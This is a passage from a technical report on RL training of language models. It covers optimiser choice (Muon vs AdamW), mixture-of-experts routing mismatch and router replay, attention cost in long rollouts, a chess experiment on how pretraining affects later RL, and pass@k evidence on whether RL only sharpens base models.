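| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.8 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

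SGD may have failed here, despite the tie that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because its learning rate was too low. Theirs was 5,000 times the top of this range. If Chen and colleagues kept SGD within the range, it would have barely changed the models, and its scores would be close to the base models'. Muon's scores are only slightly higher at every size, so it may also have learned too slowly rather than collapsed. Chen and colleagues don't give a scaling convention for Muon in their account of the tuning, so it is hard to tell how large its steps were.

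The noise explanation also fits the ALFWorld results poorly. Fan and colleagues derive a signal-to-noise ratio under GRPO that is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$ for large groups, where $p$ is the model's success rate. All else being equal, the ratio is about 25 times lower at a success rate of 1% than at 50%. If noise were the cause, Muon should do worst on tasks the model rarely solves. Yet in ALFWorld, the smallest model reached a late success rate of only about 0.1 with AdamW under GRPO, and Muon roughly doubled it.

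Ruan and colleagues tested a related prediction by switching off the part of GiGPO that compares individual actions, which should make the reward signal less informative. Muon's average gain in late success fell from 0.19 to 0.08, as the noise explanation predicts. But they had only three pairs of runs, and one pair accounts for nearly all the difference.

The two groups used different models, tasks, answer lengths and learning rates, any of which could explain why Muon worked in one case and failed in the other. According to Ruan and colleagues, the documentation for NeMo RL, Nvidia's library for RL on language models, reports minor gains from introducing Muon after pretraining.

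### Keeping the pretraining optimiser

Another possible explanation for the failures is a change of optimiser between stages. If Qwen's developers pretrained with AdamW, as most developers did at the time, then all the Muon runs above switched optimisers after pretraining. Two studies of supervised fine-tuning, by Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) and by Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), found that such a switch can be harmful. Ruan and colleagues summarise the two studies as showing that a model pretrained with Adam and fine-tuned with Muon can forget more for the same amount of learning, especially at a badly chosen learning rate, and that keeping the same optimiser tends to work better.

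Switching from AdamW in pretraining to Muon in RL can't be enough on its own to cause collapse, because Muon also improved Qwen models on ALFWorld. The switch could still make Muon more sensitive to the learning rate or reduce its gains. If models do better when RL uses the same optimiser as pretraining, an experiment that starts every optimiser from the same AdamW-pretrained model is biased towards AdamW.

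More developers now pretrain with Muon, and they face the opposite choice. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, list DeepSeek and the developers of GLM-5 among Muon's users. They pretrained small language models of 124 and 354 million parameters with Muon and with Adam, then fine-tuned them on other text. The Muon models did better, and their internal representations spread information over more directions.

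If the Muon models had a similar advantage in RL, the gain would carry over through the base model, whichever optimiser the developer used for RL. But the experiments gave both optimisers the same training budget instead of stopping at the same loss, so the Muon models may have done better simply because they were better pretrained. The experiments also cover only supervised fine-tuning, on models far smaller than the one for which Wen and colleagues found no benefit on benchmarks.

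Kimi K2 and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 were both pretrained with Muon and then trained with RL, so Muon pretraining does not prevent successful RL. Neither model has a published version pretrained with AdamW but otherwise identical, so we can't tell whether Muon pretraining made their RL more or less efficient. To find out, someone would have to pretrain one model with each optimiser to the same loss, then run RL on each model with Muon and, separately, with AdamW, tuning the learning rate for each of the four combinations.

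## Mixture-of-experts models and cheaper attention under RL

A developer can change the optimiser between pretraining and RL, but RL normally inherits the architecture of the base model. Mixture-of-experts layers and more efficient forms of attention reduce the compute needed for each token, so they could reduce the compute used for rollouts even if RL needed just as many of them.

### How a token reaches its experts

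Each block of a transformer has an attention layer, which relates a token to earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters, and a dense model runs every token through all of those parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward layer with many separate networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

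The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix to get a score $s_i$ for each expert. It keeps the set $S$ of the $K$ highest scores and combines the outputs $E_i(x)$ of those experts:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x) \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

With $K = 2$ and scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two use no compute.

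*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which only 0.85 billion are active for any one token. Most of its layers have 384 experts, from which the router picks 12 for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

### Estimates from 2 to 20 times

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the twofold compute-equivalent gain they credit to mixture-of-experts models doesn't change with scale. Forethought argues that the gain is probably larger and grows with compute, and cites two scaling studies.

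The higher estimate comes from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They ran more than 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters and fitted a version of the Chinchilla law with an extra term for the size of the experts. By their fit, a dense model needs 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP, and over 40 times as much beyond $10^{25}$.

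Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and predicted an efficiency gain of just over 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP for a design that activates about 3% of its experts. They attribute the gap between their estimate and that of Krajewski and colleagues partly to tuning, because they adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, while Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout. The design with the higher estimate also activated a smaller share of its experts, which raises the gain.

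Tian and colleagues then tested their prediction by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by less than 0.01. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a wide set of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, though the dense model scored much higher on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (48.0 to 35.7). Since the dense model has 7.2 times as many active parameters, the result supports an efficiency gain of about seven times when measured by loss, but it is weaker evidence that the two models are equally good at every task.

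Both studies find that the gain grows only moderately with scale. Tian and colleagues' fitted coefficients imply that it grows about 1.6-fold for every hundredfold increase in compute. Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply growth of about 1.3-fold, compared with 3.6-fold for the transformer's lead over the LSTM.

Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the total efficiency gain from 3,360 to about 11,800. The higher total would probably overstate progress up to 2023, because designs with many small experts became common only later. But the factor of 7 suggests that recent architectural progress has been faster than the factor of 2 implies.

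An earlier study by Clark and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage over dense models as they grow, but it trained every model on the same amount of text. Mixture-of-experts models do best with more text and less compute per token than dense models. Under Tian and colleagues' allocation rules, the best dense model for $10^{22}$ FLOP trains on about 180 billion tokens, and the best mixture-of-experts model trains on about 320 billion. The mixture-of-experts model uses about 56% as much compute per token, so a developer with the same pretraining budget gets a better base model and cheaper rollouts.

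### Two engines, two sets of experts

In most RL systems, an inference engine generates the rollouts and a separate training engine recomputes each token's probability before updating the model. Their results differ slightly even with identical parameters, and the 32-bit output layer reduces this mismatch. A slightly different input changes a dense model's output slightly, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can also change which expert runs.

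Suppose a model has one such layer with $K = 2$ and chooses between two possible next tokens. The inference engine gives experts A, B and C scores of 2, 1.001 and 1.000, while the training engine gives them 2, 1.000 and 1.001, so the rollout uses A and B but the update uses A and C. If the three experts give the chosen token log-odds of 1, 2 and −1, the weighted log-odds are 1.27 in the inference engine and 0.46 in the training engine. The token's probabilities are then 0.781 and 0.613, respectively.

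Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the importance ratio, which weights each token in the loss, into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability in the inference engine and $\pi$ is the probability in the training engine, each given the preceding text. "Old" refers to the parameters that produced the rollout. The first factor measures the mismatch between engines, and the second measures how much the model has changed since the rollout.

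In the example, the mismatch factor is 0.613/0.781, or 0.79, before any update. If an update then makes the token 10% more likely, the full ratio is 0.86, as if the token had become 14% less likely. If the token is in a wrong answer, a recipe that clips the full ratio at 0.8 would ignore it from the start, because 0.79 is already below that limit.

Errors of this size also undermine the usual justification for token-level objectives. The exact weight for a rollout is the product of all its token ratios, which varies too much to be useful. Zheng and colleagues write each ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and show that the usual token-level objective in effect replaces the product with $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$. For 1,000 tokens with $\delta_t = 0.0001$, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.100. With $\delta_t = 0.001$, they are 2.72 and 2.00. The approximation is therefore accurate only when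 the two engines agree closely and the model has changed little since generating the rollout.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing differs between inference and training. They generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, then ran the same text through the training engine. About 10% of routing decisions changed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of token probabilities was 2.4 times as large as in the dense Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

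### Replaying the router's choices

Ma and colleagues address this by recording which experts the inference engine used and making the training engine use the same ones. The training engine still computes the weights $g_i$ from its own scores, so the router can keep learning. This replay reduced the KL divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the dense model's 0.00064, and increased the running time by 3.45%.

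They compared replay with two alternatives. GSPO averages its ratio over the length of the answer, so a single misrouted token matters less. Truncated importance sampling weights each token by the mismatch between engines, capping the weight at 2. The table gives the best average score on four maths benchmarks in runs of up to 180 steps. The fine-tuned model had learned from example answers before RL.

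| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Best score | Collapse |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | Step 120 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO | 66.8 | None |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO with replay | 68.1 | None |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO with replay | 69.0 | None |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with correction | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with replay | 71.8 | None |
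| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with both | 70.1 | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with correction | 69.2 | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with replay | 70.7 | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with both | 69.2 | None |

Every run with plain GRPO collapsed, and no run with replay did. Training the model to fix software bugs gave the same result, and replay raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 31.8% to 38.6%. Differences of one or two points between the stable methods mean little because each score is the highest point in a single run.

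Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, found replay less useful in some conditions. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but generated rollouts in 8-bit precision, which widens the gap between engines. When they made one update per batch, plain policy gradient with the mismatch correction worked best. Adding replay did not help, and without the correction, training collapsed quickly with or without replay. They suggest that Ma and colleagues reached a different result because their runs were short and their rollouts more precise.

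The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Zheng and colleagues added replay to a recipe that already included the correction. In the matching comparison on Ma and colleagues' base model, replay also made no difference, and the result was 69.2 with or without it. Replay improved on the correction alone only on the fine-tuned model.

Zheng and colleagues needed both replay and clipping to keep training stable when they made several updates per batch. They compared Ma and colleagues' method, which replays the inference engine's expert choices, with an older version that replays the choices the training engine made before the updates. The older version did better with two updates per batch, and Ma and colleagues' method did better with four or eight. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a drawback of replay, which is that it trains the model with experts its router might no longer choose.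 They consider this worth accepting only when the routing would otherwise shift a lot. All the stable runs reached similar peak scores, so replay and clipping seem to keep training stable without raising the peak score.

Work in 2026 has made replay more practical, but the search for alternatives continues. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a production RL system with replay built in, and *T1* (2026) uses it to train agents on long terminal tasks. Both record routing over whole multi-turn episodes. *PR2* (2026) adds the objection that fixing the route can keep gradients from reaching experts that the router would start to use after later updates. *Router Drift Control* (2026), from October, proposes another way to limit the damage when routing changes between rollout and update.

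Mixture-of-experts models therefore have a problem in RL that isn't apparent from their pretraining gain. But a fix that adds 3.45% to the running time reduces a sevenfold saving only slightly. These experiments compare mixture-of-experts models with and without a fix, so they can't show whether they need more or fewer rollouts than dense models.

### The Scout run

Khatri and colleagues ran the same RL recipe on their 8-billion-parameter dense model and on Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts. They trained Scout for 50,000 GPU-hours and fitted their sigmoid to the first 16,000, and it predicted the scores up to 45,000 well. By the fitted values, the run had made 90% of its possible gain at 16,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 45,000, so there was limited room for the prediction to fail.

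| Model and setting | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain | Steepness $B$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B dense, standard batch | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 8B dense, large batch | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Scout passed the dense model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. If Scout used the standard batch of 768 rollouts, it took roughly 1.8 million rollouts to do so, compared with about 15 million in the dense model's longest run. This eightfold difference overstates how much faster Scout learned, because the dense model's run had nearly levelled off halfway through, and any model with a higher ceiling would pass such a plateau sooner.

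The run was also unusually stable. Fewer than 2% of Scout's answers ran past the length limit, whereas rates of 10% to 15% had often destabilised the smaller model. Runs with GSPO, however, diverged on Scout, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint didn't help. Ma and colleagues had found GSPO stable on a different mixture-of-experts model.

These results don't isolate the effect of the architecture. Scout has twice as many active parameters as the dense model and many times as many total parameters, and the two were pretrained differently. Its higher ceiling could come entirely from being a larger and better base model. Khatri and colleagues present the run as a test of model scale.

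Tian and colleagues' two models would allow a fairer comparison because they had the same pretraining data and reached nearly the same loss. If Ling-mini-beta needed seven times as many rollouts as the dense model to reach a given score, its compute saving would disappear.

### Why attention costs more in long rollouts

In standard attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so attention compute per token grows with the length of the text, while the rest of the network uses the same amount of compute for every token. RL rollouts are often longer than pretraining sequences, so attention should take a larger share of their compute.

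The compute needed to generate a token can be roughly estimated from the published dimensions of Tian and colleagues' two models. Each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, plus $4 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}$ FLOP for each earlier token. The dense model has 28 layers and a width of 4,096, and Ling-mini-beta has 20 layers and a width of 2,048. Both support sequences of 8,192 tokens in pretraining. In RL, Zheng and colleagues allowed rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens in most of their runs and 65,536 in some. The table shows the average compute per token over all positions in a sequence of the given length.

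| Sequence length | Attention's share, dense | Attention's share, Ling-mini-beta | Dense compute relative to Ling-mini-beta |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,192 | 13% | 28% | 5.9× |
| 32,768 | 38% | 61% | 4.5× |
| 65,536 | 55% | 76% | 3.9× |

The mixture-of-experts design reduces compute in the feed-forward layers but not in attention, so the sevenfold advantage in active parameters reduces total compute by a smaller factor as rollouts get longer. More efficient attention then helps more. If a new method cut attention compute to a tenth, Ling-mini-beta's compute per token would fall by a factor of 1.3 at 8,192 tokens, 2.2 at 32,768 and 3.2 at 65,536. The same architectural change would therefore reduce compute per token much more in RL than in pretraining, whereas forecasters who discount pretraining gains usually assume the opposite.

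FLOP counts leave out memory, which often limits the speed of generation. To avoid repeating work, an inference engine stores intermediate results for every earlier token. In 16-bit precision, the dense model's stored results take up about 3.8 GB for one rollout of 32,768 tokens. Sixteen such rollouts need 60 GB, compared with 12 GB for the model's parameters. The engine also has to read the stored results again for each new token, so attention that stores less could speed up generation by more than the table suggests. Mixture-of-experts models are at a disadvantage on memory, since the engine must hold all 17.5 billion of Ling-mini-beta's parameters, about 35 GB, but uses only 0.85 billion at a time.

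Adding GPUs doesn't shorten long rollouts, because a model generates its tokens one after another. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the length of the answers sets a minimum time for each round of generation. Developers who want to use more hardware instead make several updates from each large batch, and those extra updates made replay necessary. Faster attention reduces the minimum generation time.

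### From cheaper generation to cheaper RL

Assume again that generation takes up 70% of the cost of RL. If it becomes three times cheaper and nothing else changes, the total falls to

$$0.30 + \frac{0.70}{3} = 0.53$$

of what it was, an overall gain of 1.9. Even free generation would give a gain of only 3.3, because the other 30% would remain.

The 70% is an assumption, but the little evidence available suggests it is not too high. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, 64 of the 80 GPUs, or 80%, generated rollouts. With that split, a threefold cut would let about 21 GPUs do the work of 64, so the whole run would need 37 GPUs instead of 80, a 2.1-fold gain. Other systems could divide the work quite differently, especially if rollouts are short or the model has to wait for outside tools.

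These calculations may understate the benefit, since the training engine also has to compute attention over the same long rollouts. If more efficient attention reduced the compute needed for updates by the same factor, the total would fall threefold however it was divided between generation and updates.

MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that MiniMax released in 2025, uses lightning attention, a form of linear attention that replaces the comparison with every earlier token with a running summary of fixed size. MiniMax also trained the model with the CISPO loss and the 32-bit output layer, both of which can improve RL without any change in attention, so we can't tell from the total cost of training M1 how much lightning attention saved. A fixed-size summary also has to discard some information. If that made the model worse at using its own earlier reasoning, it might need more rollouts to reach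 the same score, which would offset part of the saving.

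## Does better pretraining speed up later RL? A chess experiment

Mixture-of-experts layers and faster attention can reduce the compute needed for each rollout, but there is no particular reason to expect the model to learn more from each one. A stronger base model might learn more, which is the point of Greenblatt's phrase "smarter base models". Testing this requires many base models pretrained to different levels, which would cost far too much with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore used small models that play chess.

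### A small copy of the training pipeline

The models are ordinary transformers trained on chess moves. Four tokens encode each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in games people played on the website Lichess in 2022. The longest runs covered about 52 billion tokens.

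They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 puzzles with written-out reasoning. The reasoning is a list of possible continuations, written as chess moves rather than words, followed by the line the player should choose. The same 200-million-parameter model supplied the continuations for every model, and a chess engine picked the best one.

The last stage was RL with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the puzzle's only solution and 0 otherwise. Shen and colleagues ran this stage from 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The type of architecture, the optimiser (AdamW), the fine-tuning data and the RL recipe stayed the same.

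### Two effects on the learning curve

Most of the runs ended well before their scores levelled off, so Shen and colleagues could not reliably fit the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues use for RL. They fitted the log-linear law instead:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R$ is pass@1, the share of single attempts that solve the puzzle, and $C$ is the compute spent on RL. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference budget, here $10^{20}$ FLOP, and $R_{\text{ref}}$ is pass@1 on the fitted line at that budget. $B$ is the gain in $R$ from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Better pretraining could raise $R_{\text{ref}}$, $B$ or both.

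It raised both. The score at the reference budget depends closely on the pretraining loss $L$, measured on games the model has not seen. The fitted curve is

$$R_{\text{ref}} = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

and it accounts for 98% of the variation between runs. All four model sizes lie near this one curve. A small model that has seen many games and a larger one that has seen fewer therefore score about the same after RL if their losses are equal.

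The slope $B$ rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to $B$, and ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4.

To test the law, they predicted each run from the other 35. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the model's measured loss, and 1.9 points when they predicted the loss from the model's size and number of tokens. The typical error was 4.8 points when they predicted all the 680-million-parameter runs from the smaller models.

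The reference budget far exceeds the compute used to train the smallest models. Even if every answer were the maximum length, a 20-million-parameter model trained for 5,000 steps would use less than $10^{19}$ FLOP, so its $R_{\text{ref}}$ comes from extending a line more than tenfold beyond the data. The smallest models' runs were also the only ones that had started to level off, so the line probably overstates what these models would reach.

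A longer-pretrained model might have a steeper slope $B$ because it learns faster, because it has a higher ceiling, or because its runs happen to cover the steepest part of the sigmoid. Puzzle difficulty also affects the slope, since it changes which part of the sigmoid the runs cover. Shen and colleagues fitted the law on two intermediate difficulty levels because the strongest models were close to the maximum on the easiest puzzles and had low slopes there.

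Shen and colleagues provide some direct evidence about ceilings. They fitted full sigmoids to the ten runs with 20-million-parameter models, using a wider set of puzzles. The fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. Fitted ceilings can be unstable, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed, but fitting error alone is unlikely to explain such a large spread.

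### The same pattern in mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model of about a billion parameters. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical web text, and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They gave each version a short final stage of pretraining with a falling learning rate, trained it on one pass through about 860,000 worked solutions, and then ran up to 3,000 steps of GRPO on maths problems.

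The versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to chess. But all 14 versions come from a single pretraining run of one model, so loss fell only because the number of tokens rose. The chess data separate the two slightly because they include models of different sizes. Shen and colleagues call the comparison qualitative and publish no coefficients for it, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is in language models.

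### How to divide the compute

With a fixed compute budget, more pretraining leaves less compute for RL. For each model size, Shen and colleagues took models at different stages of pretraining, used the remaining compute for RL, and recorded the best score at each total budget. These scores form the compute frontier.

For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the compute rose from 5% to 32% along the frontier. At low budgets, starting RL early gave worse results because the extra RL did not make up for a weaker starting model. At higher budgets, additional pretraining helped less, so it was better to use a larger share of the compute for RL.

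A little calculus explains what those shares mean. At the best split, moving one FLOP from pretraining to RL must leave the score unchanged, which gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{pre}}} = \frac{\partial R/\partial \ln C_{\text{RL}}}{\partial R/\partial \ln C_{\text{pre}}}$$

When compute is split in the best way between pretraining and RL, the ratio of the two budgets equals the ratio of the score gains from increasing each by the same percentage. If the best share for RL is 5%, a 1% increase in RL compute raises the score a nineteenth as much as a 1% increase in pretraining compute. If the best share is 32%, it raises the score nearly half as much.

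Shen and colleagues also calculated a frontier from the fitted law, on which the best share for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. The score hardly changes near the optimum, so the exact shares matter little, but the upward trend remained when they allowed for this.

All these shares are measured in FLOP, which leaves out much of what makes RL slow. RL involves generating text one token at a time, which uses a GPU less efficiently than pretraining does, so RL's share of GPU-hours would be larger.

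### A twofold pretraining gain, worked through

If a new optimiser makes each pretraining token worth two, as in the C4 example, one can estimate its effect on RL by assuming that a model of the same size was pretrained on twice as many tokens.

Shen and colleagues fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to their chess models. They found an irreducible loss of 0.412 and exponents of 0.401 for parameters and 0.679 for tokens. They did not publish the other two constants, so the example starts from an assumed model with a loss of 0.50 and the best split between parameters and tokens. The token term then makes up 0.401/(0.401 + 0.679), or 37%, of the loss above 0.412.

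Doubling the tokens multiplies that term by $2^{-0.679}$, or 0.62, which lowers the loss to 0.488. The scores in the table come from the formula for $R_{\text{ref}}$ and from a separate, looser fit for the score before RL.

| | Original pretraining | Twice the tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining loss | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Score before RL | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Score after $10^{20}$ FLOP of RL | 24.2% | 27.8% |

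The score after RL rises by 3.6 percentage points. The gain depends somewhat on the starting loss, and would be 2.8 points from a loss of 0.45 and 2.3 points from a loss of 0.60.

Doubling the tokens also raises the slope. With a coefficient of 0.017, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grows by 0.017 × 0.301, or about half a percentage point. The advantage is therefore smaller in a shorter run, about 3.1 points at $10^{19}$ FLOP.

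At a loss of 0.50, the published fits for $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP differ by 3.8 points, so the original model gains about that much from ten times as much RL. Doubling its pretraining tokens gives nearly the same gain. The model with twice the tokens would reach 24.2% with about $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP of RL, roughly a seventh of what the original needs. RL's share at this point should be about 22% by the rule for the best split, which is consistent with the calculated frontier.

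The saving would also apply to rollouts. Shen and colleagues count 10 FLOP per parameter for every token in a rollout: 2 to generate it, 2 to run a reference model that limits how far the policy can drift, and 6 for the update. For a model of fixed size, using a seventh of the RL compute therefore means using a seventh of the tokens, and a seventh of the rollouts if answers stay the same length. This is a gain in sample efficiency, the kind Greenblatt had in mind.

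Part of this could be a head start, since 1.3 of the 3.6 points in the example were there before RL began. But in the fitted law the two curves move apart as RL continues, whereas a head start worth a fixed number of rollouts would matter less and less, and the curves would converge. Even if the lines were parallel on a logarithmic scale, the better model would need the same fraction of the original's compute to reach every score, so starting from the same score, it would still gain more from each additional rollout.

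The factor of seven is much less certain than the direction of the effect. RL raises the score so little per tenfold increase in compute that a small change in score corresponds to a large change in compute. If the true gain were 2 points, which is easily possible given the law's typical errors, RL compute would fall by a factor of about 3.

The effect would probably also be smaller in ordinary language models, because chess loss falls unusually fast with more data. Doubling the tokens removes 14% of the reducible loss in the example, but would remove 10% with the constants Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to text. Shen and colleagues warn against treating their chess coefficients as predictions for language models.

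### More tokens are not a better algorithm

The example assumes that a lower pretraining loss has the same effect on RL however it is achieved. Shen and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the number of tokens and the size of the model but not the pretraining algorithm. A better optimiser could lower the loss by the same amount without training the model on any extra games, and the effect on RL might be different.

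The best reason to expect the same response is that models of different sizes lie near one curve for $R_{\text{ref}}$. Increasing model size and training on more tokens both reduce loss, and both led to similar scores after RL. An improved algorithm would be a third way to reduce loss, and it should also lead to similar scores if loss captures most of what matters about a base model.

The slope, $B$, gives a reason for doubt, because in the law it depends on tokens and parameters, not on loss. Taken literally, the law implies that a better optimiser would raise the whole learning curve by 3.6 points but leave its slope unchanged. Shen and colleagues found that loss also predicted the slope fairly well on the intermediate puzzles, but much less well on easier ones. We can't tell from their data whether a model improves faster under RL because it predicts moves better or because it has seen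 a wider range of positions.

The distinction matters because extra data could help a model learn useful patterns that are so rare they hardly affect its average loss. Suppose one position in 10,000 calls for an unusual sacrifice. Training on twice as many games gives the model twice as many examples of it. An optimiser that learns common patterns faster could produce the same average loss while leaving the sacrifice almost as unlikely as before, and RL on a puzzle that requires it would then have little to reinforce. The opposite could also happen if the new optimiser is especially good at learning from rare examples.

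A twofold gain from a better optimiser could therefore help RL more or less than pretraining on twice as many tokens. The effect of a gain from better pretraining text is even harder to estimate, because better text changes what the model has seen as well as how well it predicts.

### Whether RL only sharpens the base model

How much a better base model matters also depends on what RL does to it. RL might only make the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening, or it might teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

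The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 80% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 51% because the model now rarely solves the second problem, even with 256 attempts.

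Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew, often once it reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

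Lucky guesses could produce such a result, because wrong reasoning sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models solved. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems the researchers could judge. Coding problems showed the same crossover, even though a program has to pass a set of tests, which is very hard to do by guessing.

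They also argue that the RL model's answers were already likely under the base model. They measured this on only two problems, using perplexity, which averages the log-probability of an answer over its tokens. Perplexity is a weak test of novelty because one unlikely token barely changes it. In a 1,000-token answer, a decisive token with a probability of 0.001 raises perplexity by less than 1%, so an answer can look ordinary even if the base model would almost never take the crucial step.

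Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve, though they leave open whether much longer training could exceed that limit.

Cheng and colleagues tested this with up to 1,024 attempts per problem and got mixed results. BoxNet, in the table, is a planning task in which the model moves coloured boxes to their targets. The RL training used only mathematics problems.

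| Model and benchmark | pass@1, base | pass@1, after RL | pass@1024, base | pass@1024, after RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

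The two AIME rows are weak evidence. Each difference comes from two of 30 problems, and three of those four problems were solved only one to three times in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues note that a problem never solved in 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 0.29%.

BoxNet is stronger evidence that narrowing is not universal. On one BoxNet problem, the Gemma base model failed all 1,024 attempts, and after RL it succeeded 749 times. If its original success rate was at most 0.29%, RL made success at least 250 times as likely. This could still be called sharpening, since the original rate may not have been zero, but in practice it differs little from learning something new.

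Cheng and colleagues also used another language model to classify the strategies in Qwen's answers, with 16 answers per problem from before RL and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same problem. Some of these strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 10% of the time has about a 19% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. They also prove, in a simplified model, that reweighting existing strategies can by itself either broaden or narrow coverage.

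A chess position has few enough legal moves that Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability a 50-million-parameter model gave each one, before and during RL. Uniform sharpening would raise every move's probability to the same power and rescale the results to sum to one. The best-fitting transformation of this kind accounted for only 17% of the change in the model's move probabilities after 750 steps.

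On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that already ranked among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already preferred. These mixed effects help explain why RL raised pass@1 for the larger models but left pass@16 nearly flat. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same amount of RL did.

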